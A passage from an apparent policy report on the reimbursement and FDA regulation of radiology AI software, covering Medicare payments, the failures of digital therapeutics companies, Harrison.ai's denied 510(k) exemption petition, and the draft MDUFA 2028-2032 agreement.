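Medicare temporarily pays hospitals extra for using some new technologies. In fiscal 2027 it will add up to $137.53 per case for an Aidoc triage product that flags urgent findings on body CTs, according to the American College of Radiology. The add-on generally covers no more than 65% of a technology's cost, which implies a cost of about $212 per case. Hospitals receive it only for Medicare inpatients whose care costs more than the standard payment, and it normally ends after two or three years. Hospitals then have to decide whether the software is worth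 buying without the add-on.

Hospitals can justify buying imaging AI if it saves staff time or brings in patients. Umar Ahmed, an analyst at Signify Research, told Radiology Business that for most products the return on investment "just doesn't make sense" if only the radiology department benefits. His firm put worldwide revenue from medical imaging AI at about $749 million in 2024, mostly from three or four uses, including stroke triage and two heart CT analyses. Stroke triage shows that hospitals will buy AI without a permanent billing code if it gets patients to treatment sooner.

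### How often Medicare pays

A study published in September 2025 measured what happens when radiologists bill Medicare for AI software that runs as an online service. The team examined claims for 23 services from 2018 to 2023. Morton, in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, reported the results:

| Period | Services billed | Services paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,507 | 424 | 28% |
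| 2019 to 2022 | 28,299 | 22,097 | 78% |
| 2023 | 53,586 | 17,014 | 32% |
| All six years | 83,392 | 39,535 | 47% |

The middle row is the total minus the first and last years. The widely quoted "one-third" therefore describes 2023 alone. Medicare paid for more than three quarters of the services in the four years before that, but the share fell sharply as billing rose steeply. The researchers couldn't see why Medicare denied particular claims. Some may have lacked paperwork, and others may have fallen under local rules that excluded the service, so the figures don't show that Medicare considered two thirds of this software worthless.

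Medicare's payments to radiologists were also concentrated in one service, FFR-CT, which accounted for $7.8 million of the $8.0 million paid over the six years. All the other services together earned radiologists about $200,000, half of what the startup with the 30-month budget spends in a month. The denied claims would have been worth $16.4 million.

Private insurance shows a similar pattern. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues searched the claims of 16 million adults over the same six years and found 14,133 paid uses of AI software, three quarters of them FFR-CT. Both studies counted only services that had a billing code, so they left out software that hospitals buy from their own budgets, including most triage products.

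### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed a category called Software as a Medical Service. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) described it as the agency's first attempt to pay for such software as its own category, instead of including it in the payment for another procedure. CMS issued the final outpatient rule on November 3 (Muoio, 2026, *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*). Bettelheim reported that Medicare recognized the category that month, but that CMS is still working out what such services are worth (2026, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*).

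*CMS Released CY 2027 HOPPS Proposed Rule* (American College of Radiology, 2026) lists what CMS proposed to pay hospitals for each outpatient use. The last row shows the payment for a simple X-ray, the kind Imidex's software would read.

| Service | 2026 rate | Proposed 2027 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plaque analysis from heart CT | $950.50 | $950.50 |
| MRI analysis of tissue composition, such as liver fat | $950.50 | $950.50 |
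| FFR-CT | $877.34 | $850.50 |
| CT analysis of tissue, such as a lung nodule | $650.50 | $650.50 |
| Comparison of brain MRI with earlier scans | $243.77 | $250.50 |
| Simple X-ray, with or without AI | $88.91 | $97.91 |

The listed software services mostly measure something a radiologist doesn't routinely report, so CMS can treat them as separate services. Software that marks nodules helps with a reading Medicare already pays for. A hospital could therefore bill $650.50 for software that assesses a lung nodule on CT but nothing extra for software that finds one on an X-ray. The 2026 changes would not have given Imidex a payment.

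CMS also made one route to payment harder. Companies whose devices have Breakthrough designation have been able to get the inpatient add-on by showing only that their technology is costly enough, because the designation substituted for proof of substantial clinical improvement (California Hospital Association, 2026). For applications from fiscal 2028 onward, every company must prove that improvement. A Breakthrough designation will therefore be worth less to investors.

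In November, CMS also published a roadmap that proposes paying for AI based on patients' results, including in screening and prevention. It does not create a payment that startups could budget for next year.

### Why the FDA's evidence doesn't satisfy insurers

The FDA cleared VisiRad XR on evidence that it helped radiologists read old scans. Insurers want to know whether using the software makes patients healthier and what it costs, which studies of old scans usually can't show.

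Imidex would have had to show that its marks led to earlier treatment of lung cancer without too many needless CTs. In the earlier example, the software helps a hospital catch 76 more nodules in 50,000 X-rays. If one in 20 of those nodules is cancer, the hospital would diagnose about four more cancers a year. A study would need about 1.3 million X-rays to find 100 extra cancers, compared with the 600 in the reader study the FDA accepted, and then years of records to learn whether those patients lived longer.

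Insurers have reason to be cautious. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, has discussed how to reward software that measurably improves clinical care. The American College of Radiology reported that commission members worried separate payments encourage companies to push for higher prices. If Medicare had paid $50 for each use of VisiRad XR in the example, it would have spent $2.5 million a year at one hospital, or $625,000 for each additional cancer detected.

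Startups have to pay for the FDA's evidence and insurers' evidence from the same budget. The startup with the 30-month budget has $1.2 million left when its 510(k) clearance arrives, enough for three months. If a study for insurers takes 18 months and spending stays at $400,000 a month, the company needs another $6 million before any insurer has agreed to pay. Each extra month of FDA review leaves $400,000 less for that study. The company may then close with a clearance and no sales, and outsiders will blame the market, even though the company spent the money that might have built one while waiting for the FDA. Some founders try to collect both kinds of evidence in one trial, but this makes the trial longer and delays the FDA filing. Proposals to coordinate the FDA's and Medicare's reviews are meant to address this gap between clearance and payment.

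### Three companies that sold software treatments

Pear Therapeutics, Akili and Better Therapeutics made software for treating patients rather than for imaging, but they are useful comparisons because all three got FDA authorization and then struggled to get paid.

Pear sold prescription apps for addiction and insomnia. The FDA authorized its first in 2017, so Pear had more than five years to build a market before it filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. In 2022 it had revenue of $12.7 million and a net loss of about $75 million. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers for refusing to pay for treatments he said worked. Its assets sold for about $6 million in bankruptcy court.

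In June 2020 the FDA authorized Akili's video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In 2023 the company had revenue of $1.7 million and lost about $59 million. It gave up on selling by prescription that year and began selling directly to consumers, and in 2024 another company bought it for about $34 million.

Better Therapeutics had much less time. The FDA authorized its app for type 2 diabetes in July 2023, and the company laid off its staff in March 2024, before it had significant sales. Eight months is too short to learn whether insurers would have paid. It is the one company of the three that a faster or cheaper route to authorization might have helped, because it would have had more cash when it started selling.

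The imaging companies have one advantage over these three, because hospitals can buy their software without waiting for an insurer. But they have a weaker claim to a separate payment, since marking an X-ray is part of reading it, while a treatment is a separate service.

### Telling an empty account from weak demand

The first things to check in judging whether the FDA's timeline caused a company's failure are how much cash it had on the day of authorization and how long it sold the product afterward. Pear sold its product for five years after authorization, so the timeline is an unlikely cause of its failure. A company that had only three months of cash left at authorization never really tested its market.

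Hospitals' behavior during free pilots is better evidence of demand than their letters of interest. If most hospitals stop using the software after the pilot, price isn't the main obstacle. If they keep using it but won't sign a contract, the company has a payment problem that more time might have solved.

Researchers can also compare a product's use before and after insurers start to pay. FFR-CT spread while insurers paid for it, which suggests that payment matters, but its makers had also spent heavily on clinical studies, and use might have grown because doctors believed those studies. A fairer comparison would be between hospitals where local Medicare rules covered a product and similar hospitals where they didn't.

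Finally, the experience of rich companies can show whether poorer ones failed only for lack of money. Bayer, the German drug and chemical company, could afford to wait for customers, yet it decided in 2025 to leave the radiology AI platform business (Ridley, 2025, *Week in Review*). This single exit may reflect a change in Bayer's strategy, but it fits Ahmed's account of a market in which sales come from a few uses.

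None of these questions can be fully answered for Imidex from the public record, which contains no cash balance, pilot results or sales. The lack of a separate payment, the extra work for radiologists and the small gain in accuracy suggest weak demand, and these problems would have existed regardless of when the FDA cleared the software.

### Selling to a larger company

Companies can also disappear through acquisition. Bigger firms are assembling sets of imaging tools, partly because hospitals don't want to install and manage dozens of programs. Online marketplaces that offered many vendors' algorithms were meant to solve this problem, but Ahmed told Radiology Business that small products get lost in them.

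RadNet, which runs imaging centers across the United States, has been among the most active buyers through its DeepHealth division. It bought iCAD, a breast imaging company, and in 2026 DeepHealth made a deal with Gleamer, which began with software for bone X-rays. DI Europe's *DeepHealth and Gleamer Outline Vision for AI Scale and Consolidation in Radiology* (2026) gives no price and calls the deal both a partnership and a combination. Gleamer's founder, Christian Allouche, expects the field to consolidate around a few large platforms. In September 2025, GE HealthCare announced a similar plan to buy icometrix, which makes AI for MRI scans.

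RadNet depends less on an insurer's decision than a startup does. If software saves RadNet's radiologists ten minutes an hour, the company can read more scans with the same staff and earn the ordinary fee for each. It can also test a product on its own patients before selling it to other providers. An algorithm can therefore be worth more to RadNet than it was to the startup that built it.

A startup may be acquired because it succeeded or because it was struggling and sold at a low price. Comparing the price with the money investors put in can help distinguish the two, as can checking whether the buyer kept the staff and still sells the product. Gleamer was growing and had a broad set of products when DeepHealth acquired it. Imidex sold its algorithm and data to a buyer it didn't name. Its labeled X-rays may have been worth more than its clearance, because the buyer could use them to train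 software for seven other findings.

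## Ways to shorten the wait

A company can cut months from its schedule under the current rules, mainly by choosing carefully what it asks the FDA to authorize and by doing more of the work in parallel. Larger reductions would require changes by the FDA or Congress.

### What a company can do now

The choice of claim affects the wait most. The startup with the 30-month budget, which spends $400,000 a month, saves seven months if it finds a claim with a predicate and files a 510(k) instead of a De Novo request. But the easier product may not sell. Imidex took a detection product through the 510(k) route and put itself up for sale 16 months after clearance. Each claim a company adds later needs its own study and usually its own 510(k). A narrow first claim therefore suits a product that hospitals would buy on its own, as many have with stroke triage.

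The startup can also ask the FDA for feedback while it is still building its model. The budget includes four months for feedback after the model is finished. If the startup asks in month 8 instead, it gets a decision in month 23 with $2.8 million left, rather than in month 27 with $1.2 million left. The risk is that the FDA may want a different ground truth or mix of patients after the startup has already paid for some of its scans. That is a much smaller problem in month 12 than in month 24, when the application is under review. Asking early doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Kintsugi and the FDA discussed the ground truth in three successive annual meetings.

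Some companies sell abroad first. Harrison.ai wrote in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that its software was available in more than 40 countries and in use at more than 1,000 sites, when it had nine clearances in the United States covering 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CTs. Foreign sales bring in money and show a company how its software performs in ordinary use. But satisfying foreign regulators also takes time, and employees who support foreign hospitals have less time to prepare a 510(k). If the startup launched abroad in month 16, when it freezes its model, and made $100,000 a month after costs, it would have an extra $1.1 million by month 27. That would cover the $400,000 shortfall that a second round of FDA feedback would otherwise cause.

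Grants and government contracts let founders raise money without giving up shares, which matters most when a company is short of cash and investors offer poor terms. However, the money usually pays for specified work, which doesn't include waiting for the FDA. Spectral AI's income from BARDA, for example, fell as its review began. Grants are therefore better suited to funding data and trials than to supporting a company during a review.

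### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) doesn't speed up the first authorization. It saves time afterward, because the company can make the changes listed in the plan without a new application for each one. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in December 2022, and the FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three parts. The startup with triage software for brain bleeds might write them like this:

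1. **The planned changes.** The startup wants to retrain its network on more scans so that it finds more bleeds, and to accept scans from a fourth manufacturer's machines. It can't list outlining the bleeds, because that would turn a triage product into a detection product.
2. **The protocol for making and testing them.** The startup describes how it will collect new scans, keep test scans apart from training scans, retrain the network and release the update. It also sets a pass mark in advance. For example, it might test each new version on at least 300 bleeds from hospitals that supplied no training data, and discard any version that finds fewer bleeds than the cleared one.
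3. **The impact assessment.** The startup weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and together. Training on the fourth manufacturer's scans could make the software worse on the other three, so the protocol has to repeat the test on all of them.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After clearance, the startup can retrain the network, run the test, keep the results on file, and send hospitals the new version with updated labeling. The startup can't release a version that fails the test, and it has to file a new 510(k) for any significant change that isn't in the plan.

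This partly solves the problem of software becoming outdated during review. With a plan, the startup could prepare a better version during the review and release it soon after clearance, without another five-month review. It would still need new test scans and experts to read them, which often take longer to get than the FDA's decision. The plan also gives the reviewer more to question in the first application, so a company with only three months of spare cash might reasonably leave it out.

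An early imaging example is Caption Guidance, which coaches users through capturing heart ultrasound images. The FDA authorized it in February 2020 along with a plan for later changes, which the agency highlighted in its 2021 action plan for AI software. In March 2026, the FDA approved Claire, Perimeter's device for checking the edges of removed breast tissue, together with its change plan. Such a plan helps Perimeter more than most imaging companies, because significant changes to an approved device otherwise need a PMA supplement.

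### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked the FDA for a much larger change. Under the terms in Federal Register (2025), the government's official notice, a company with one clearance for triage software could add other triage products without a new 510(k). A company with one clearance for detection, diagnosis or combined software could likewise add products of any of those three kinds. In return, companies would have to monitor their products after sale, give users more information and meet training requirements.

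The special controls would have stayed in force, so a company would still have had to run the studies they require, but it could have started selling without first showing the results to the FDA. Harrison.ai estimated in *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* that the affected product codes make up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

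The petition would not have directly helped a startup with its first product, which would still have needed a 510(k), but it would have helped with the second. Skipping a five-month review could have saved the startup with the 30-month budget up to $2 million, or less if it already had sales. Investors might also have paid more for a first clearance that made later products easier to bring to market.

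Harrison.ai's main argument was that the United States trails other countries in radiology AI. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that, according to the petition, manufacturers cut their products down for the American market to a few narrow tasks on particular kinds of scan. Harrison.ai says that radiologists elsewhere can use software that looks for more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray, and that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, which faces a shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

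The gap in available products seems real, and the company is a good example of it. But the 1% figure measures use, and FDA review is only one reason use is low. Hospitals pass over many cleared products because nobody pays them extra for using the software. The fact that a product is sold in Britain or Australia also doesn't show that detecting every one of its many findings helps patients there.

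### What radiologists said

Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The two big radiology societies took different positions.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) asked the FDA to decline the petition, which would have covered entirely new products as well as updates to old ones. Its main argument was that radiology AI can fail without anyone noticing. A broken scanner is obvious, but when software misses a nodule, the image looks normal and the radiologist has no reason to look again. RSNA also argued that one good product doesn't guarantee another, because a model for mammograms and a model for lung nodules deal with different patients, images and errors.

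RSNA did agree that the present rules fit AI badly, since a locked model can't adapt when scanners or patients change. It wants the FDA to make PCCPs mandatory and stricter, with detailed version histories and a way for both hospitals and vendors to report poor performance. That would help radiologists notice when an update changes their software. It would also add work to every startup's first application, which would probably lengthen the initial wait, even though PCCPs are meant to remove the wait for later updates.

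The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed nor rejected the petition, but listed ten conditions for the FDA to consider if it granted the request. The petition would let a company get clearance for software that marks tooth decay and then sell software that diagnoses breast cancer without FDA review. In one of its conditions, the College suggested accepting only earlier clearances for the same type of device, in a relevant kind of scan and area of the body, and using similar technology. Under that condition, a clearance for a small single-purpose network wouldn't exempt a product built on a foundation model from review.

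The College's members also worried that without FDA review, hospitals would have to check products themselves, which no insurer pays them to do. A large academic center might manage this, but a community practice with six radiologists would have to trust the manufacturer. The public would also lose the FDA's published summary of each 510(k), which is often the only free description of how a company tested its product. The College saw a problem for the companies too, because a permanent billing code requires FDA clearance where the law calls for it, and nobody knew how the coding panel would treat an exempt device.

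### Why the FDA refused

If the FDA doesn't answer a petition of this kind within 180 days, the law treats the petition as granted. The agency denied this one on April 1, 2026, about three weeks before the deadline.

The law lets the FDA exempt a class II device from 510(k) review only if that review isn't necessary to assure the device's safety and effectiveness. The agency generally asks whether the device has a history of risks or misleading claims, whether what makes it work safely is well understood, and whether a change to the device would alter its class. It also asks whether users would readily notice a harmful change or, if not, whether the change would materially raise the risk of injury or misdiagnosis.

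For imaging, the most important dispute was over whether users would notice changes in the software's performance. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists can, because they look at the same images. The FDA disagreed, Carey reported. A radiologist reading a mammogram can't tell for certain whether the software's mark is a true or false positive until the patient has had a biopsy, and by then the software may have contributed to a wrong diagnosis. This objection is strongest for subtle findings, because radiologists can spot obvious errors at a glance, such as a rib marked as a lung nodule.

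The FDA also rejected the idea that a clearance shows a company's competence. A clearance means that one device matched one predicate, and the skills to choose cases or set the ground truth for one disease may not carry over to another. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the agency would not accept manufacturer-run plans in place of its own review. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA said it legally could not grant the exemption, whereas Harrison.ai had maintained that existing law allowed it.

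In its refusal, the FDA looked at all the 510(k)s it had cleared under one product code for this kind of software over several years. It had put every one on hold, partly because of problems with the testing methods or results, even though many of the companies already had a clearance. The FDA cites this as proof that experienced companies still need review, while Harrison.ai takes it as a sign that the agency expects the wrong evidence, since it seems unlikely that every company is careless.

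The number covers a single product code and isn't enough to show whether the holds were worthwhile, which depends on what companies did during them. If companies changed their software or narrowed its use because a test had exposed a weakness, the reviews protected patients. If they mostly rewrote descriptions of tests that were already sound, the reviews added months of delay for little benefit. The FDA has the files and could count how often each happened.

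### The company's reply

The FDA suggested PCCPs and more pre-submission discussions as alternatives. Harrison.ai replied that a PCCP doesn't address its main complaint, the amount of evidence needed to get a product that detects many findings cleared in the first place. It endorsed proposals from others' public comments to let standalone tests replace reader studies, accept more foreign data, and count time saved for clinicians as a benefit.

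Dropping reader studies would help startups most. It would remove the four-week gap between reading sessions, the search for readers and the risk of a null result. The American College of Radiology has said that reader studies may matter less if the FDA makes sure that only people qualified to read scans unaided use these products. Imidex's study is a reason for caution, because its radiologists' specificity fell by 8.6 percentage points when they used the software. Testing the software alone can count its false marks but can't measure how often radiologists will believe them.

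Harrison.ai also asked the FDA to track how often companies drop findings or narrow their claims in response to its feedback. This would be cheap and would fill a gap in the evidence on how regulation affects startups. The FDA counts refusals and withdrawals, but if a company cuts its product from 40 findings to four and gets it cleared, the FDA counts that as a success.

### Collecting the evidence after the sale

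The petition was one version of a broader idea of letting companies sell sooner and provide more evidence later. The scientific case for this is good because data from everyday use can expose weaknesses that studies before clearance miss, as they seem to have done for Aidoc's embolism software. Insurers also want this kind of evidence, so a startup might pay for one study and use it for both the FDA and insurers.

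Running a study after clearance instead of before it delays the expense but doesn't reduce it. If the FDA let the startup with the 30-month budget run its six-month study after clearance, the decision would come in month 21, with $3.6 million left. The study would then use $2.4 million, leaving $1.2 million in month 27, the same as if the study had come first. The startup could begin selling six months earlier, but that is worth little unless hospitals are ready to buy.

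The main objection is that a company has little reason to finish the study once its software is on sale. Suppose the software had a sensitivity of 95% in the small test before clearance, and a larger study would cost $1 million. Confirming the 95% would keep existing customers, but a result of 87% would drive some of them away. The company therefore does better by recruiting slowly, and it can do so without being dishonest because a startup has more urgent uses for $1 million. Some companies will also close before they finish, leaving hospitals with unsupported software whose accuracy is still uncertain.

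The FDA can't rely on complaints to fill the gap. The American College of Radiology points out that a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes the report and moves on, and rarely submits anything to the FDA's malfunction database. The College proposes requiring manufacturers of exempt devices to connect them to an independent national registry and to sell only to hospitals that have agreed by contract to send it data. The College runs such a registry, Assess-AI, and would benefit from the rule. But the rule would take the decision to collect data away from the manufacturer, which has the most to lose from what the data might show. Hospitals would still be unpaid for their work.

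A deadline would give companies a stronger incentive to collect data after clearance. If a clearance expired after two years unless the company supplied confirming data, as Lee and colleagues have suggested, the company would have to choose between paying for the study and losing the product. Regulators would have to enforce this even against software that hospitals had come to depend on, which is harder than refusing clearance at the start. The case for letting companies collect evidence after the sale is weak without an expiry date or an equally strong penalty. If there is one, the approach seems worth trying for triage software, where a missed scan waits its normal turn, before software that influences a diagnosis.

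### The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032

The FDA and the device industry have negotiated the next five-year agreement on fees and review goals. The draft letter *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032* records the FDA's side of the agreement.

| Subject | Current agreement | Draft for fiscal 2028 to 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k), average total time | 108 to 112 days in fiscal 2027 | 128 days in 2028, then 124, 120, 116 and 112 |
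| PMA, average total time | 270 to 285 days in fiscal 2027 | 285 days every year |
| 510(k) decision | 95% within 90 FDA days | Same |
| De Novo decision | 90% within 150 FDA days | Same |
| Feedback before filing | 70 days | 70 days, or 45 for narrow follow-up questions |
| Time to answer questions on a De Novo | 180 days | FDA will pursue a new limit, possibly 360 days |

Under the draft agreement, the 510(k) goal for fiscal 2028 would be at least 16 days longer than the one for fiscal 2027, then fall by 16 days to reach 112 days in 2032. The longer goal is more realistic, because applications filed in fiscal 2025 have averaged 141 days so far. *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA officials described the aim as more consistent reviews rather than shorter ones. If reviews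 fell to 112 days, the startup with the 30-month budget would save 29 days, or about $380,000.

The new 45-day follow-up would start by December 30, 2027. A company could use it for one topic, in about ten pages, within 180 days of the end of an earlier pre-submission. The FDA wouldn't review a full clinical protocol this way. It intends to answer within 45 days, but its 70-day goal is firmer and applies to 90% of pre-submissions, up to 5,000 a year. The FDA received 4,502 in fiscal 2025, so a modest rise would exceed the limit, and most later requests would be answered only as staff time allowed. Questions that one reviewer could answer in half an hour wouldn't need a pre-submission.

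The FDA would meet with De Novo applicants in the first 30 days so that they could explain the device to reviewers. Instead of declining a weak request outright, it could send a "not grantable" letter, wait for the company's answer, and aim to decide within 75 days of receiving it. The new letter and a longer time limit might have saved some of the 30 requests from fiscal 2024 that the FDA declined or deleted. They would most help well-funded companies, since a 360-day hold would cost the startup with the 30-month budget about $4.7 million.

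The draft would also make permanent a pilot program of FDA advisors for Breakthrough devices and extend it to all medical specialties by October 2027. If a product would benefit from a new Medicare coverage decision, the advisors would aim, in 90% of cases, to bring Medicare's staff into the discussion within 21 days of settling the topic. A company could then ask both agencies about the same study before paying for it. This could shorten the wait between clearance and Medicare payment, but it wouldn't guarantee payment. A 510(k) startup without a Breakthrough designation couldn't join the program.

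According to the FDA, application fees for small American companies would fall in fiscal 2028, and a small business could have its registration fee waived without proving hardship. Some first pre-submissions would cost $2,000, which the FDA would credit toward the later application fee.

### Would it have helped Kintsugi?

The agreement would have done little for Kintsugi, given how the company proceeded. Kintsugi never reached the stage where an introductory meeting or a "not grantable" letter could help. A complete waiver of its De Novo fee would have saved enough to pay for about four days of operations. Its four pre-submissions were about a year apart and each covered several subjects, so they probably wouldn't have qualified for the 45-day answer.

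Kintsugi could have used the new option by sending a short follow-up on the ground truth alone after each main meeting. Each 45-day answer would have saved 55 days compared with the 100-day cycles that Grace Chang described, or about $600,000 at the company's rate of spending, if it had nothing else to do in the meantime. That might have settled the ground truth question in the first year instead of the third.

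Early talks with Medicare might have mattered more, because investors had to worry about payment as well as authorization. Kintsugi would have needed a Breakthrough designation to join the program, and the best time to join would have been during or just after its 2024 pilot. Medicare might have asked for a larger study than the company could afford, but Kintsugi would have learned this with more cash left and could have changed its plans or sold the technology sooner.

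### What Congress still has to do

The draft takes effect only if Congress renews the FDA's authority to collect device fees, which expires at the end of September 2027. A lapse would be serious for companies under review, because fees pay for most of the review program's staff time.

Congress can also add its own changes to the user fee renewal. Brossi, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization*, point to a February report by Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee, as a sign of which FDA reforms might go into the bill. Since then, the Democrats have won both houses. A headline in RAPS's *This Week at FDA* said the midterms might influence the renewal, but a senior FDA official said they probably wouldn't, in RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed the renewal.

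Even if Congress acts on time, a startup that files in the summer of 2027 will be reviewed under the present rules. The De Novo meetings would apply only to requests the FDA receives on or after October 1, 2027, and the FDA has given itself until September 2029 to produce a pre-submission template for De Novo studies.
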